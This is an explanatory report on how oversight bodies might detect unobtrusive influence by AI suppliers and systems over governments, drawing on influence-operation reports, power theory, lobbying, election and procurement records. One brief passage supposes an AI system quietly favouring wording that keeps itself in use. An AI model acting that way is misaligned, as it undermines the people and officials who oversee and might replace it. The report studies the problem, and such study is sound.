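# Detecting influence that makes no demands and seeks no attention: AI systems, their operators and the signs of lock-in

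## What is influence without demands, and why do the usual methods miss it?

An actor has demand-free influence if it gained its power to affect decisions without making a request, a threat or a public argument. An AI company can gain such influence over a government when officials rely so heavily on its product that they start to plan around it. An AI system might, in principle, gain it too. Lobbying registers and counter-propaganda teams are meant to expose actors who are trying to get something, so there is little here for them to find. The practical question is what an oversight body, such as an audit office, a regulator or a legislature, could look for instead, and whether it could do so while the influence is still reversible.

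An imaginary case shows why this influence is hard to detect. A state benefits office buys an AI system to summarise claim files. The trial goes well, so managers extend the system to drafting decision letters and later to sorting appeals. Experienced caseworkers retire and the office does not replace them. After three years, the only complete version of the office's rules for reading a claim is in the instructions staff have written for that system. Then a legislator proposes a bill that would make AI suppliers open their systems to outside inspectors, and asks the office for comments. The office's lawyer worries that the supplier might raise its price or leave the market, so she suggests a softer clause, which the legislator accepts. The supplier has asked for nothing, and its managers may not know about the bill, but the bill is weaker because the office depends on the supplier.

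In this case, the supplier is the system's operator, the company, agency or person that builds, runs or controls it. Dependence is how much of its ability to work an institution would lose without a particular supplier or system. Lock-in means that an institution or public could not leave an arrangement, even if it wanted to, without more expense or disruption than it could bear. An office that uses one system for every letter but could move to a rival within a month is dependent but not locked in. An indicator is a measurable quantity that an overseer tracks because it should change when influence grows, such as the share of decision letters that the system drafts. A baseline is the level or trend that the indicator would show if nothing unusual were happening. Without a baseline, a figure of 80 per cent means very little, since any office that adopts a useful tool will eventually use it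 for most of its letters.

### How investigators find ordinary influence operations

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a group believes or decides, usually while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, regularly publishes reports on operations it finds among its users. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them".

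OpenAI published a larger pair of cases on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They controlled it through an invented person and recruited local staff, who did real research in good faith and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

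According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In one report, they claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the local education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, but OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

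Between July 2025 and October 2026, the Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles about the US-Iran conflict in about a dozen outlets, pitching them under the names of seven invented journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's transparency data placed his account in Iran, and X's data showed a connection through a "West Asia android app".

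Investigators in such cases work from a fairly stable set of traces. They can identify fake accounts by location or history. OpenAI distrusted the 17,000 followers of an X account called Focus Lens News because somebody had opened it in 2014 under another name, posted for three days and then posted nothing until 2024. Links between supposedly separate outlets show coordination. In the campaign that OpenAI described in August 2026, one ChatGPT user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries, and some of those channels promoted the same fake institute. Language mistakes can point to a hidden sponsor. The institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word that no German or English writer would choose. Investigators also look for repeated or copied material. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 came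 from elsewhere on the internet.

After analysts find an operation, they ask how far it spread. OpenAI uses the six-level Breakout Scale. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* defines level 1 as a campaign that stayed within a single community or platform, and level 6 as one that triggered a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence. The Russian front reached level 5, the highest that OpenAI had recorded for an operation it disrupted. The Iranian articles reached level 4, and the Iranian social media comments only level 2.

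### What remains when there is no message and nothing to hide

Hardly any of these methods work on the benefits office. The supplier's sales staff use their own names, and the sponsor's name is on every invoice. Thousands of officials may send similar queries on the same morning, but so do the users of any office software. The Breakout Scale gives an odd result because there is no message to count or trace. Nothing has spread, yet a law has changed, which is the sort of effect that belongs at the top of the scale.

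The Social Research Center is a halfway case. Its staff were sincere and most of its published work was original, so its output alone would have given readers little evidence of an influence operation. The concealment gave the operation away, along with the operators' habit of typing their internal paperwork into ChatGPT. If an openly named funder had paid for the same staff and research, investigators using the usual methods would have concluded that it was a think tank.

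OpenAI finds these campaigns because it can see its customers' accounts, but searching those accounts for foreign agents will not measure the company's own influence with a government that buys from it. When OpenAI reported on foreign campaigns against American data centres, CyberScoop pointed out that the company was not neutral, since it was raising money to build such centres. OpenAI's evidence may still be perfectly good, and it did not claim that foreigners were driving the domestic opposition.

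Influence is covert when somebody hides who is behind it or what they want, and unobtrusive when it draws no attention, whether or not anyone is hiding anything. A network of false accounts that floods a platform with comments is covert but obtrusive. The benefits office's contract may be listed in a public register for years without anyone reading it, which would make it unobtrusive but not covert.

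Exposure also affects the two differently. It damages a covert operation, whose credibility depends on a lie, but doesn't always end it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *the influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the fake institute's website stayed online and kept posting. If a newspaper published the benefits office's contract, the office would still need the system.

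### What political theory has to offer

Political scientists argued over a very similar problem from the 1950s to the 1970s. Robert Dahl defined power simply, saying that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, he looked at actual disputes over urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations and asked whose preferences won. Different groups won on different issues, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. The method is clear and other researchers can repeat it, but it requires a dispute, and there was none in the benefits office.

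Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that a powerful group may never need to win an open dispute if it can stop the dispute from starting. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this nondecision-making, which they defined as "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to “safe” issues" by working on a community's values, institutions and procedures. They also distinguished power, influence and manipulation, which most writers blur. A has power over B when their values conflict and B gives way for fear of a sanction. A influences B when A changes B's course without any threat, open or tacit. A manipulates B by disguising the nature and source of a demand, so that B does not know anyone is demanding anything.

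The benefits office does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Bachrach and Baratz assumed that B perceives a demand even in the case of influence, and here nobody made one. The closest match is a complication they took from the political theorist Carl Friedrich, the "rule of anticipated reactions". They used it to warn researchers that a president whose bills all pass may have no power over Congress, because he only submits bills that Congress will like. In the benefits office, the lawyer trims the bill to suit a supplier who has not spoken. In a footnote they added the "rule of misanticipated reactions", for a person who gives in to what he thinks another wants and later finds that he misread the other's wishes, or that no sanction was coming. The supplier might have welcomed inspectors, in which case the lawyer changed the bill to suit a preference the supplier did not hold.

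Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), went further, arguing that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that no grievance forms and nothing has to be kept off the agenda. This would cover a public that has put its questions to one AI system for so long that it no longer wants another source of answers. Lukes's theory is the most ambitious of these and the hardest to apply, because the researcher has to say what people would otherwise have wanted and justify making that judgment for them.

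Charles Lindblom's argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977) comes closest to the supplier's position. Officials in a market economy answer for jobs and growth, but they cannot order companies to invest. They have to induce companies to do so, and so they consider what business will tolerate before any lobbyist contacts them. In a later essay, "The Market as Prison" (1982), Lindblom added that businesses can punish a government for a disliked policy without intending to, as when a firm shelves an expansion because a new rule worries it. *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom* separates two claims in this argument, that the corporation's privileged power is a problem for liberal market societies and that the corporation fits "oddly" with democratic theory.

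Lindblom's thesis drew heavy criticism, including a newspaper advertisement from Mobil Oil. David Vogel and other critics pointed to the environmental and safety laws of the early 1970s, which passed even though American business largely opposed them. This strong objection suggests that a firm's privilege depends on how badly officials need it at the time, so a government's dependence on an AI supplier should be measured case by case. An AI supplier may also have more direct influence than Lindblom's investors, who could hurt a government through the economy. The benefits office's supplier, for example, could stop the office's letters from going out.

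### Can anyone test for power that produces no conflict?

Dahl's allies had a serious reply to this. There are infinitely many non-events, and if silence counts as a sign of power, no observation could count against the claim that someone has power. An office might never complain about its supplier because it is afraid or because it is satisfied.

Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the part of this complaint about having to read people's minds. They answered that courts infer intent from behaviour and that researchers can do the same through close observation, though they conceded that there is no mechanical shortcut. This answer works better for motives than for events that never happened. A fuller answer starts from Dahl's own definition, which already refers to what B "would not otherwise do". Every claim about power, including one about an open vote, involves a comparison with something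 that did not happen, though some of these comparisons are better than others.

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) gives a good example of influence without demands. Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, and both had filthy air. East Chicago passed a smoke-control law in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which had founded Gary and dominated its economy. The company took almost no public part in the matter, but its reputation was enough to keep local politicians from raising it. Lukes treated the study as proof that power can be researched even when there is no visible conflict. The evidence is limited because the study compares only two towns, which also differed in other ways (Gary had a strong party machine, for example). Still, the claim could have failed, since the comparison would have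 given it little support if East Chicago had been just as slow.

An oversight body could make the same kind of comparison between agencies that rely on a supplier to different degrees, or between an agency's comments on draft laws before and after it adopted a system. Lukes's kind of power will be harder to test this way, because the researcher needs people who have not used the system, and they become scarce as it spreads.

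### Four ways the same influence can arise

The softer clause in the inspection bill could have come about in any of four ways. In the first, the operator sought influence deliberately. Executives at the supplier priced the trial below cost because they wanted to become indispensable and expected deference to follow. They made no demand, but their plans and emails record the aim.

In the second, which is Lindblom's case, the cause is ordinary commerce. The supplier wanted renewals and wasn't thinking about legislation. Its influence over the office is a side effect of selling a good product, and a search of its files would turn up sales targets.

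The third possibility is an AI system pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose the lawyer used the system to draft the comments on the bill, and the system tends to favour wording that keeps it in use, whatever its makers intended. The evidence would then be in the system's outputs, not in the company's files.

Finally, there is drift, which no one intends. Each manager took a sensible step, the caseworkers retired on schedule, and the office ended up unable to work without the system. Drift does not require a seller, since an office that ran a free, downloadable model on its own computers could lose its experienced staff in the same way.

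The right remedy depends on the cause. A penalty may deter a scheming executive, but it does nothing about drift, which hiring and training are more likely to fix. Identifying the cause is less urgent for detection, since an overseer can measure how much an office depends on a system before knowing how that dependence arose.

### Gradual disempowerment and the call for indicators

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers an extreme case of drift. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, and that the loss could become permanent. According to the paper, large social systems serve human wishes partly because people influence them explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice. People also have implicit influence, because states and markets have always needed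 human labour and thought, and so have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does the work, people lose this implicit influence even if nobody votes for that.

Their historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue, needs little from its taxpayers and tends to listen to them less. A state that ran on the profits of AI might do the same, and it would also have fewer human officials and soldiers who could refuse an order. The benefits office is a small example, because the caseworkers who retired were also the people who might have objected to an unjust rule. All of this could happen through companies, governments and individuals following their local incentives, without what Kulveit and colleagues call "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". Losses in one area also make losses in the others more likely, as when economic power buys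 political influence.

This argument rests on incentives and analogies, and it does not measure how far the process has gone. One agency's reliance on one supplier does not prove the argument. Elected governments can still legislate against a supplier they need, as American legislators did against business in the 1970s, and rival suppliers may keep any one of them from becoming indispensable. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition is part of the problem, since it pushes every institution to hand over more work, whichever supplier gets it.

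"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes several measurements. For the economy, it suggests tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. For culture, it suggests the proportion of widely consumed content that people create. For politics, it suggests AI's role in forming policy and the complexity of legislation, as a rough proxy for whether people can understand it. It also calls for early-warning indicators of feedback loops between these areas, and for studies of AI's part in lobbying.

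They admit that many of these systems lack an external reference point, and that nobody yet knows how to tell AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. Legislation shows why the missing reference point matters. Statutes were growing longer and harder to read well before anyone drafted them with AI, so an overseer could learn little about AI from a rise in complexity without first knowing how fast it was already rising.

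## What can lobbying records reveal, and what do they leave out?

Lobbying disclosures solve part of the baseline problem. American companies have reported their federal lobbying every quarter since 2008 under much the same rules, so an overseer can see how fast a company's lobbying spending was rising before anything unusual happened. But the benefits office's supplier would have had nothing to report.

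### What companies must disclose

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people who lobby for pay, contact officials more than once, and spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. A company that employs such a person must register once its lobbying costs pass $16,000 a quarter, the threshold since 2025. It then files quarterly reports listing its total lobbying spending, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, the chambers and agencies it contacted, and its lobbyists' names.

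Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, filed a typical *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter. It names seven lobbyists and the institutions lobbied, which were the House, the Senate, the White House Office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The subjects include export controls, military procurement and acceptable use policy, but for many bills the entry reads only "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". The report does not show which officials the lobbyists met or whether Anthropic supported a given bill, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not require that information.

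The Act also exempts congressional testimony, public comments on proposed rules and written answers to officials' requests for specific information. It covers contacts with Congress and senior executive officials, but not with most career civil servants. If a supplier's engineer spends a year teaching agency staff to use its product, the visits will probably never appear in a filing. State lobbying falls under separate laws. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), and the federal reports would not have shown that registration.

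The European Union's Transparency Register is based on a 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It covers more than the American law, including indirect methods such as publicity campaigns, and organisations must join it before they can meet commissioners. They report their costs once a year, usually as a range. The register doesn't cover replies to direct requests for facts, data or expertise, or submissions made under a contract with an EU institution. Those exemptions make sense, but officials who rely on a supplier will send it many such requests, and the register won't cover its replies.

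Foreign-agent laws are meant to expose hidden sponsors. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, anyone who does political work in the country at a foreign principal's order or request must register with the Justice Department, disclose the payments and label the material. Britain started a similar scheme in 2025. Such laws suit an operation like the Russian-run research centre in Latin America, but they are of little use when an agency downloads a foreign AI model, because no one is acting on a foreign principal's behalf.

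### How much AI companies spend

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown very quickly, from $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $360,000 a year later and $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to filings collected on Legilist, a site that tracks lobbying. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.02 million a year later. The older technology companies still spend far more. The table combines first-quarter figures, mainly from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), with second-quarter figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

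| Company | First quarter of 2026 ($ million) | Second quarter of 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.36 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | about 2.4 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 |

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) reports a combined total of nearly $6 million for the same three companies, with each setting a record.

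POGO's growth rate implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the figures in The Next Web add up to $4.42 million for the same companies. The gap probably comes from different counting methods. Outside lobbying firms file their own reports on what clients pay them, and a tracker that adds these to a company's own report will count some money twice, since the company's figure should already include those fees. The Anthropic totals in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* are also higher than those in the company's own filings. An overseer who switched trackers between quarters could easily mistake a difference in counting for a surge in spending.

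Fast growth can make a small lobbying spender look dominant. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but rose by only $1.2 million. Meta cut its spending by about $900,000 over the same year and still spent more than four times as much as Anthropic. In the second quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about 15 per cent of what the seven largest technology companies did. The eight largest US defence contractors spent $19.68 million. Meta remained the biggest spender in its group in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

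Lobbying staff numbers look similar. Munis reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than half of whom worked for Alphabet and Meta. The pattern fits young companies opening Washington offices, and on its own it is weak evidence of anything more.

Totals for all AI-related lobbying are much larger. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that clients paid Washington lobbying firms almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. This figure is a poor measure of the AI industry's influence. The search terms included "robotics" and "smart glasses", and the analysts could not separate the AI work from the rest when a firm's report listed several issues. The total also includes opponents of the AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which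 paid lobbyists more than $1 million. It leaves out what companies report spending on their own lobbyists, and the fees of advisers who never register.

### Election money

The AI industry also put money into the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

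In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First supported him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. After that the networks grew cautious, and a week before the general election only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Because it preferred safe seats, most of its winning candidates would have won anyway, so counting them would tell us almost nothing about its power.

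Election records have their own gaps. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. Adding the gift to election totals would therefore be a mistake, but the gift would not show up as Anthropic's lobbying either.

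### Why spending may fall as influence grows

Lobbying is a demand, so all these figures measure only the visible part of influence. They can even move in the opposite direction to influence. Anthropic's spending dropped from $1.01 million to $840,000 in the last quarter of 2025, then almost doubled during its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June 2026 that took Anthropic's models offline. The company's lobbying spending for that quarter was higher still. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic spent more because it was in trouble. The defence contractor L3Harris cut its lobbying by almost 45 per cent in one quarter, but few people would take that to mean the Pentagon no longer needed its equipment.

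A supplier that officials cannot do without has less reason to pay for lobbying. If officials already consider its interests before they draft a rule, as Lindblom argued they do with business in general, its lobbying spending could fall as its influence grows. Spending can also fall for more ordinary reasons. The legislation may have died, or the company may have shifted its money to state lobbying or a trade association. An overseer should therefore compare lobbying spending with a second record, such as the company's government contracts. Suppose spending stays flat for two years while agencies rely more on a supplier and keep softening the rules that affect it. That would justify asking the agencies why, though it would not prove anything.

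### People who move between companies and government

An overseer could also track staff moving between government and AI companies. All eight Anthropic lobbyists listed on Legilist had held government posts. One was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another left a House member's office a year later. This is normal in Washington, where companies hire lobbyists largely for such experience, so the figure means little without a comparison with other industries.

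In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen measured what these connections are worth by following lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by about 24 per cent. The lobbyist's knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients must have been paying for access to the senator.

Moving between government and private firms does not always make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement than their colleagues. Strict enforcement may show potential employers a lawyer's skill. But the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

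For AI, the most useful records would show what people did before and after moving between government and industry. An official who chose a supplier and joined it six months later deserves more attention than a press secretary who became a lobbyist. Overseers should also watch for moves from industry into government, especially when an agency fills its technical posts with people from the company whose systems it buys. Lobbying filings miss most of these moves because engineers and product managers rarely register as lobbyists.

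### Funded experts and committee seats

Donors can also pay for the people who advise lawmakers. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in 2023 that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics pointed to the foundation's ties to leading AI companies. Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows' policy work. That may well be true, but a fellow could share a funder's outlook without being instructed to. The public can check who pays a fellow much more easily than whether the money changed the fellow's advice.

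A 2017 case shows how hard that second question is to answer. The think tank New America dismissed a team that had praised a European fine against Google, one of its major donors. The New York Times reported that Google's chairman had expressed displeasure, but New America's president blamed the team leader's conduct and denied that Google had played any part. A major donor may not need to ask for anything if the people it funds can guess what it wants.

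Large samples provide better evidence. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues examined comments on US federal regulations between 2003 and 2016. After a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were closer in content to the company's than those of other nonprofits. Regulators' discussions of the final rules also resembled the company's comments more closely when its recent grantees had commented too. Companies may have picked nonprofits that already agreed with them, but an official who counts these comments as independent support will still be misled.

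Seats on advisory and standards bodies are easier to count. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security created an AI safety board whose 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Committees of technical experts write the standards that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that companies and consultancies held 55 per cent of the seats on the main committee. Some of that is unavoidable, because few other organisations can spare an engineer for years of meetings. An overseer would learn more from minutes and drafting records than from the membership list, since one active member can write most of a standard.

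### Tracing company wording into law

Text matching looks for a company's wording in a bill or regulation. It can work without any disclosure from the company, provided that the company's documents are public or an investigator can obtain them. A typical search has five steps:

1. Collect the company's position papers, comments and proposed clauses, along with every dated draft of the law.
2. Break each document into short overlapping runs of words, perhaps five or six words long.
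3. Use a search index to pick out pairs of documents that share many of these runs, because comparing every passage with every other would take too long.
4. Line up the passages in each pair, allowing for small insertions and deletions, and score the match. Long matches and rare phrases count for more.
5. Check the dates, and have a person read the best matches in context.

In *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016), Matthew Burgess and colleagues searched American state bills for text shared with model legislation from interest groups, with an alignment method that biologists use to compare DNA. They found about 14,000 cases. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 of them had become law.

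False matches between lobbying documents and legislation are common. Statutes are full of stock phrases, such as "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which an analyst has to discount by checking how often they appear in unrelated bills. Two documents may also share a source. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in terms close to those used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so a company paper quoting the OECD definition would match the Act without having influenced it. Sometimes the company copied the legislator. A lobbyist and a legislative aide who draft with the same chatbot might also produce similar sentences without having seen each other's work.

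The method misses reworded ideas and is poor at finding requests to leave something out. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, as Billy Perrigo reported in Time the following year. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. A search for OpenAI's sentences in that text could find nothing even if the company's argument had persuaded legislators. An overseer should compare successive drafts and look for deletions or softer verbs. This comparison might also have caught the change to the inspection bill in the benefits office case.

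### When does influence become capture?

Shared wording shows at most that a company had influence. Regulatory capture is a stronger charge, and Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), objected that scholars make it too easily. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry's "intent and action" repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. To prove it, an analyst must first say what the public interest requires, specifically enough for critics to challenge. The analyst must then show that policy moved from that interest towards the industry's, and that the industry wanted the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

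American limits on chip sales to China are a good test of what lobbying records can reveal. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, the limits cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales. In 2025 Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times. Trump relaxed the limits in July, and in December he also allowed sales of the powerful H200 chip, though not of Nvidia's newest models.

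US export-control law aims partly to keep technology from strengthening a rival's military, and an analyst could define the public interest by that aim. Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who bought American chips would stay dependent on American technology, which is also a claim about the public interest. Evidence on whether Chinese chipmakers lost customers, for example, could help decide between these views. Until then, it is clear that policy moved towards Nvidia's interest, but not whether it also moved away from the public's.

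Nvidia clearly tried to influence Trump's decisions on the ban, but it is uncertain how much effect it had. The company spent $620,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Trump relaxed the ban in mid-July, so most of the increase probably came too late to explain that decision, though it could have affected the one in December. Huang's meetings may have mattered more, and they would barely register in a spending total. Trump also had other reasons to agree, including trade talks with Beijing and a share of the sales revenue for the government. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is a well-documented attempt at influence, but capture remains unproven.

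The standard usefully protects companies from being accused of capture just because a result favoured them. But because it requires intent, it also excludes drift. The benefits office weakened a bill for its supplier's sake, but if the supplier never wanted that, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture. Overseers who wait for proof of capture would therefore miss some of the influence that matters here, so they need to investigate dependence separately.

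### Does spending predict results?

The evidence is mixed on whether money buys political results. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found almost no correlation between a side's resources and its success. On most issues, policy did not change over four years, which favored the side defending it. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and congressional votes. About three-quarters of the results showed either no significant effect or the opposite of the expected one.

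Other studies find effects. Karam Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying on energy bills changed a policy's chance of passing only very slightly, but still returned over 130 per cent on average because the policies were worth so much. Donations can also improve access to politicians and their staff. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between members of Congress and local campaign donors. When the offices knew the visitors were donors, senior officials attended three to four times as often.

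These results are consistent if money mostly buys attention and small changes to obscure provisions, and seldom decides a famous vote. But in all of them, effective lobbying can look useless because companies spend most when they expect a hard fight. An actor with strong influence and no need to lobby would further lower the correlation between spending and success. A null result for spending is therefore weak evidence that a company lacks influence.

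The midterm results offer a rough test of whether election spending works. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost, Stan reports, and on the same night voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The companies' case

AI companies argue that they supply knowledge lawmakers lack, and lawmakers do need it. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, and few of the members voting on them could judge a technical claim about how a model behaves. Ian Kalin, who heads the defence AI company TurbineOne, told Bloomberg Government that his company needed "expert guides" to Washington and that some people in government could not tell one AI product from another. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff,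 2006) offers a similar theory, in which lobbyists mostly give research and labour to legislators who already agree with them, and so can be useful without changing anyone's mind.

The companies also disagree with one another, so officials can check one company's claims against another's. Munis reports that in Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill limiting developers' liability for extreme disasters, while Anthropic backed a rival bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. But rivals can also share an interest. If a rule that made it easier for agencies to switch suppliers would hurt both companies, a legislator hearing from both might never learn the case for it. Some critics see self-interest even in Anthropic's support for regulation. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat whom Earle quotes, argues that a company can benefit from rules because they hinder its competitors.

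Officials can become dependent even on good advice, and American lobbying disclosure rules exempt the written answers they request. Publishing those requests and replies would let outside experts check them. A legislature could also employ its own specialists. The US Congress did this through its Office of Technology Assessment, but closed the office in 1995, the same year it passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

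## What can procurement records show about dependence?

The benefits office's supplier had no lobbying to report, but its sales would have left records. The office signed one contract for the trial and later ones for the letters and appeals, each with a price, a date and terms for ending it. An auditor could use these records to track the office's growing reliance on the supplier well before anyone softened a bill. But purchase records can be misleading, as the US government's recent deals for AI chatbots show.

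### Chatbots for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's buying, offered federal agencies one-year deals on leading AI products. According to *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025), ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude cost a dollar per agency and Google's Gemini cost 47 cents. The offers were part of OneGov, through which GSA negotiates with technology companies for the whole government. GSA also launched USAi, a free platform where staff could try several companies' models.

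By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products under OneGov, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). OpenAI reported over a million users, including those in state and local governments. The number of people with access is weak evidence of dependence, since many of them may never have opened the product.

Spending records would have shown almost none of this. If every order had cost a dollar, the total would have been little more than $120. Some orders may not appear in federal spending data at all, because agencies generally don't have to report purchases below a threshold, which was $10,000 when the deals began. Meanwhile, federal spending commitments for AI rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, according to calculations from contract data in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford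 and Desouza, 2026). The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 per cent of the contracts' potential value. Ranking agencies by AI spending would have put the civilian ones near the bottom while their staff were getting used to chatbots.

### Tillipman's warning

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, compared the one-dollar prices to loss leaders, which shops sell below cost to attract customers. In a March 2026 paper, she argued that the low price makes a deal look safe, while running costs, reliance on the product and a weaker bargaining position appear only later. She told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account, and that most people stay with what they have because moving is such a pain.

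Tillipman accepted that the deals might not tie an agency to one product by technical means. She worried that staff would build their routines around a chatbot before anyone had negotiated the next price, and that agencies would lose some of their ability to do the work without it. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. She wanted GSA to obtain binding prices for the years after the promotion, and she wanted agencies to track their dependence during it.

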